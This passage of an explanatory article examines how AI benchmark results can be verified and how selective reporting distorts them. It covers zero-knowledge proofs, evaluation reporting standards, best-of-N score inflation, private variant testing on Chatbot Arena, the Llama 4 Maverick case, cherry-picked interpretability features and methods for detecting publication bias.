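"Some set of weights has the published hash, and the model with those weights produces these answers when given these questions and this random seed."

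Anyone can then verify the proof and grade the answers without seeing the weights. Someone other than the company should choose the seed after the company has published the hash. Otherwise the company could try many seeds and prove only the best result. A valid proof doesn't show that the model hadn't trained on the questions or that the answer key is correct.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is that producing one takes far more computation than running the model, and a single FrontierMath problem can use up to a million tokens. An option that needs less computation is a secure chip that signs a record of which program and weights it loaded, but readers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. No developer appears to have published a benchmark score for a leading model with a zero-knowledge proof, so for now readers have to rely on the company or an outside tester.

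### What reporting standards let a reader check

Most of these checks would be easier if reports included the numbers needed to do them. Three proposed standards cover different parts of this problem. STREAM lists what a developer's report should disclose about its evaluations, and was first written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. EvalCards is the short form by Dhar and colleagues. Every Eval Ever is a common data format with a shared collection of results, and it supplied the run data for *Evaluation Cards*.

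| Standard | What it records | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A description of the evaluation in the developer's report | Whether the report explains the test well enough to judge it |
| EvalCards | Benchmark, metric, prompting method and score; outside risk assessments | Whether two scores come from the same metric and prompting method |
| Every Eval Ever | Settings, scores and who ran the test; answers to single items if the contributor supplies them | Averages and margins of error; paired comparisons if item-level data exist |

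The example card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists an accuracy of 25.0% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, so the score can't come from one attempt at each problem. Repeated attempts would explain it, but a reader can't check this from the card because the form has no field for the number of attempts or questions.

Every Eval Ever comes closest to replacing the raw data. It has fields for the temperature, token limit and prompt template, and software can convert results from several popular harnesses into its format. But contributors can leave fields empty, and most entries lack at least one setting that a replicator would need. Users also have to find duplicate results themselves before doing a meta-analysis.

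EvalCards adds a way to challenge a claim, which a data format can't provide. Dhar and colleagues want every report to link to a form for questions and name the team that answers them. Developers would publish their deadlines for responding and correct confirmed errors. This would help when a reported figure fails a GRIM test, because the reader can find the inconsistency but often only the developer can explain it. For the Tier 4 score, a count next to the percentage would have been enough, as in Epoch AI's report that GPT-5 Pro solved "six problems (13%)".

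## How selective reporting distorts the record

Readers can catch errors in published numbers by checking the arithmetic, but this won't show them which results were left out. If a group runs a test five times and reports only the best score, that score passes every consistency check and is backed by genuine transcripts. Reporting bias occurs when favourable results are more likely to reach readers than unfavourable ones. Researchers call it publication bias when it affects whole papers.

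Results can go missing at five stages.

| Stage | What readers may not see | Evidence in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Tests the group expected to fail | Apparently unmeasured |
| Keeping runs | Weaker runs and model variants | Measured on one leaderboard |
| Choosing benchmarks and baselines | Tests the model lost, and stronger rivals | Measured in one branch of machine learning |
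| Choosing examples | Features that make no sense | Mostly alleged |
| Writing and accepting papers | Negative results | Asserted for AI, measured in psychology |

Selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty. Researchers tend to look for a bug when a score is disappointing and to stop looking when it is good.

### The best of several runs

If the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N runs will on average be

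best score = μ + c × σ

where c depends only on N. The table uses a σ of 5.4 points, the spread that Vaghasiya and colleagues measured on LiveMCPBench.

| Runs | c | Average gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 12.1 points |

A company that reports the best of five runs will seem about 6 points ahead of an equally good rival that ran the test once. A replicator who runs the model once should expect a score about 6 points below the published one, even though nobody made an error. Anyone who knows the number of runs (N) and the standard deviation of their scores (σ) can subtract the expected gain before comparing scores. The correction is approximate because the formula assumes normal noise, and real noise may not be normal. In the 23 LiveMCPBench runs, the best score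 was 7.4 points above the average, while the formula predicts about 10.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can also distort comparisons between models. If a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, its model will lead on about ten by chance. A table that shows only those ten makes the model look better at everything.

A company or research group can also make its results look better by comparing them with a weak baseline. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve fluid flow equations. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. That is about 60 articles, or 73% of the total, which *MetaLead* (2026) mistakenly cites as 79%. The review covers only one field, and nobody seems to have made a similar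 count for language models. Türkoğlu's finding that developers often copy their rivals' scores suggests that weak baselines would be hard to spot in language model research.

### How flexible analysis produces false findings

In 2005, John Ioannidis argued that many published findings will be false under plausible assumptions about how many hypotheses are true, how well studies can detect real effects, and how much freedom researchers have in their analysis. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) applies his argument to AI systems that do research. The calculation is

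share of positive findings that are true = πP / [πP + (1 − π)α]

Here π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, P is the power (the chance of detecting a true effect), and α is the false-positive rate.

Suppose interpretability researchers test 100 hypotheses about what particular components do, and 20 are true. With 80% power, they would detect about 16 of those 20.

| | α = 5% | α = 30% |
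|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that test positive | 16 | 16 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 4 | 24 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 80% | 40% |

Researchers can reach a false-positive rate of 30% without noticing. If they try seven independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice reaching 30% would take more than seven. The extra analyses also help researchers detect true effects. But if 20 of 100 tested hypotheses were true and researchers detected all 20, the other 80 would produce about 24 false positives, so only 45% of the positive findings would be true.

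Researchers studying a circuit make many such choices, including how to alter the prompt, which type of ablation to use and where to set the cut-off for including a component. The calculation shows how much the share of false published findings depends on this flexibility, but we can't use it to estimate that share for interpretability research because nobody has measured π or α in the field.

If the researchers publish only their positive results, readers see 40 findings, 24 of them false, and none of the 60 negative results. Suppose another group tests each of the 40 findings once, with the same power and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the findings that replicate, 91% will be true. If that group analyzes its results as flexibly as the original researchers did, only 64% will be true, so replicators benefit from preregistering their own analysis.

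### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

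How much such testing raises a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues first simulated it by drawing variants at random around an average of 1,200 points. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27, so they can't describe the same simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the size of the simulated gain is no evidence about the real site.

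The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and the 17-point difference is not statistically significant.

LMArena therefore calls the difference ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can benefit from noise if it is allowed to choose which score to keep. With a standard error of 11 points, the highest score among 27 identical copies of a model would on average be about 22 points too high.

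More votes reduce this effect. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. For n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of a score is

SE ≈ (400 / ln 10) × 2/√n = 347/√n

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's rating is 6.3 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would be rated about 14 points too high. A lead of 11 to 14 points corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, so luck alone can't turn a mediocre model into a leading one.

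Variants that really differ can produce larger gains. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models scoring between them. Singh and colleagues present these scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the gap is probably larger than usual. LMArena approves of companies finding their best model this way, because users benefit. But a company that tests 27 variants is more likely to find one that suits Arena voters than a university that submits a single model, even if both are equally good at building models.

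The part of the gain that comes from luck fades as new people vote. If the score combines all votes, then

remaining bias = original bias × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

LMArena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes. After the criticism, it announced that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. If the old votes still counted, half of the original bias would remain when the mark was removed. A company that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the mark. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the bias at once.

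The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as the system can handle. However, it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the policy had not been clear enough. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on it.

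### The Llama 4 that came second

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a developer reporting a score from a different version of its model than the one it released. The April 2025 launch announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), credited a score of 1,417 on LMArena to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

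Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to human voters. In the same statement, quoted by Willison, it released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the version that anyone could download. By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025). The drop of 30 places may look worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on the organisation's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

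The customisation explains this drop better than a lucky run would. As Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers could not tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions.

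Meta's best-known denial concerned rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used to evaluate the model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. In a longer excerpt in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, he attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to software implementations that still needed to stabilise. His denial doesn't contradict Meta's disclosure that it had used a customised model on Chatbot Arena.

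In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. If so, the problem extended beyond Chatbot Arena, and perhaps no single model achieved all the scores Meta published. Fortune (2026) also reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores, though this may refer to LeCun's interview.

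LeCun worked at Meta, but he said he had almost nothing to do with the later Llama models, so he may have been relying on colleagues. Outsiders can test the released weights on the same benchmarks, but they would need Meta's records to find out which model produced each original score.

### Selected features and missing failures

Interpretability papers often illustrate a method with a few striking features. If only 1% of an SAE's 131,000 features clearly stood for one concept, researchers could still fill a paper with examples, because they would have 1,310 to choose from. The examples would prove that such features exist, but they would not show what a typical feature is like. That requires a random sample. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen features are interpretable, the share in the whole SAE is probably between 50% and 70%.

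*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar warning, but neither measures how often cherry-picking happens. When Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's SAE work on Llama, they found that steering was unreliable. We would expect this if the published examples were unusually good, though the different model and SAEs could also explain it.

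Replicators may be unable to detect cherry-picking afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations of the form "the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been higher". One decision usually has several valid explanations, so the bank can show the most convenient one. The paper finds that even with a lot of transparency, such a choice can look the same as ordinary variation. Repeating the stated procedure doesn't prove that the original researchers followed it, or that they didn't discard other results. The same probably applies to SAE features, since a cherry-picked feature may respond exactly as described every time someone tests it.

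Researchers who search a whole dictionary for features linked to a concept can at least correct for the size of the search. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a method called knockoffs, which gives each feature an artificial copy that relates to the other features in the same way but carries no additional information about the concept. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the concept better than its copy by a large enough margin. The paper reports 129 discoveries with a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 may be false. It describes the rate as "at most 10%", but that limit holds on average over many repetitions, and a single list can exceed it. The correction also can't account for searches that researchers ran but didn't report.

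Authors can also choose which measure to show. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes an audit of papers that make causal claims, which repeatedly cited a score such as faithfulness as support without stating the assumptions that would make it evidence of a cause. Because the IOI circuit's score varied so much with the type of ablation, readers need to know which other measures the authors tried.

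Negative results are harder to count because many never become papers. *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish them because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time, and they bring few citations. Google DeepMind's published negative results on SAEs show that a large laboratory can publish such findings, but they don't show how many others remain unpublished.

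*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* summarises a comparison of psychology papers by Scheel and colleagues. Of 152 standard papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. But selective reporting almost certainly contributes, since studies with 80% power would find positive results only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. No comparable figures seem to exist for interpretability.

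Replications bring little reward. Rewriting another group's experiment carefully enough to find its bugs can take weeks, and the resulting paper may get few citations. Researchers also repeat new experiments informally, sometimes within a day, and mention the outcome only on social media. Successful replications can therefore be missing from the published record, as well as failed ones.

*Dead Science Walking* argues that these gaps now matter more because AI research assistants learn from the published literature. A model trained on few accounts of failed experiments may be biased toward concluding that an experiment worked. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how large the effect is.

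### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians have developed several ways to detect or correct publication bias from the published results alone.

**A funnel plot** shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should lie close to it. If the small studies with weak or negative effects are missing, one side of the funnel is empty. A related method fits a line to the points:

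estimate = b₀ + b₁ × SE

The value b₀ is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 2 points report an average improvement of 4 points, and those with a standard error of 6 points report 12. The line gives a b₀ of zero, so the improvement may be entirely due to selection. The pattern may also have another cause, such as easier questions in the small studies.

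A p-curve uses only statistically significant results. If there is no real effect, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 20% fall below 0.01 and another 20% between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about 74% fall below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of p-values just below 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one worked.

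A selection model estimates the effect together with the chance that a non-significant result gets published. If, for example, it estimates that journals publish non-significant results only a quarter as often as significant ones, it gives the published non-significant results more weight.

All three methods need many comparable estimates with standard errors, which AI research rarely has because set-ups differ so much between research groups. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) covers more than 2,000 reports on ways to make AI systems more efficient, but it could not use funnel plots because it recorded only whether each result was better or worse. Instead, it compared how often preprints reported an improvement with how often papers with a named journal or conference did. If authors also post mainly their successes as preprints, the two rates will look alike even when the bias is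 severe.

The correction methods need testing too, and developers may favour their own methods. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a neutral framework for comparing such methods on simulated data. One of its authors, František Bartoš, declares that he helped develop one of the methods in the comparison.

### Reporting every run and rewarding refutations

Authors could make such corrections unnecessary by reporting all their runs. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena has agreed to clarify its rules but says it has always published results only for publicly available models. Companies might stop testing early versions if every poor score became public. As a compromise, LMArena could publish the number of variants and the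 spread of their scores without naming the variants, so that readers could calculate the expected gain.

Leaderboards compiled from research papers usually keep only each paper's best result. *MetaLead* records all the results in a paper, including failed variations, so readers can see more than the best one, but it can't recover results that were left out of the paper.

A developer can also choose its best variant using one set of questions and report that variant's score on a second set. Luck on the first set then doesn't inflate the reported score, however many variants the developer tried. This works only if the developer looks at the second set once.

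Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, propose a track for critical papers at major conferences. They include a sample submission that criticises a paper chosen for a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A prominent venue would give researchers a career reason to check published work. However, a track that accepts only refutations would create a new reporting bias, because failed replications would be easier to publish than successful ones. Conferences could avoid this by accepting replications based on their plans, as journals do with Registered Reports.

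### Is fast public testing enough?

AI researchers can reasonably reply to worries about selective reporting that they post most papers as preprints, so no editor can block a negative result, and that outsiders test important models within days of release, while journals can take months to publish a correction. The Llama 4 case supports this reply, since LMArena published the released version's much lower rank within about a week.

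The dispute over Chatbot Arena also led to quick improvements. LMArena complained that its critics had omitted confidence intervals and had left open-weight models such as Llama out of the share for open models. The revised preprint of *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes the intervals and reports that 38.6% of Arena data went to non-proprietary models, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. The abstract of the version later presented at the NeurIPS conference still reports 27 private variants from one provider.

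In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they have driven progress anyway.

But fast correction depends on attention and access. Maverick was famous, anyone could download it, and a public leaderboard already existed to test it on. LeCun's claim about Meta's other benchmarks came nine months later, and nobody can verify it without the company's records. Other researchers may never try to replicate a circuit from a little-known paper, and they can't repeat a measurement of a feature inside a closed model without the company's help. Preprint servers also don't correct for experiments that researchers never write up.
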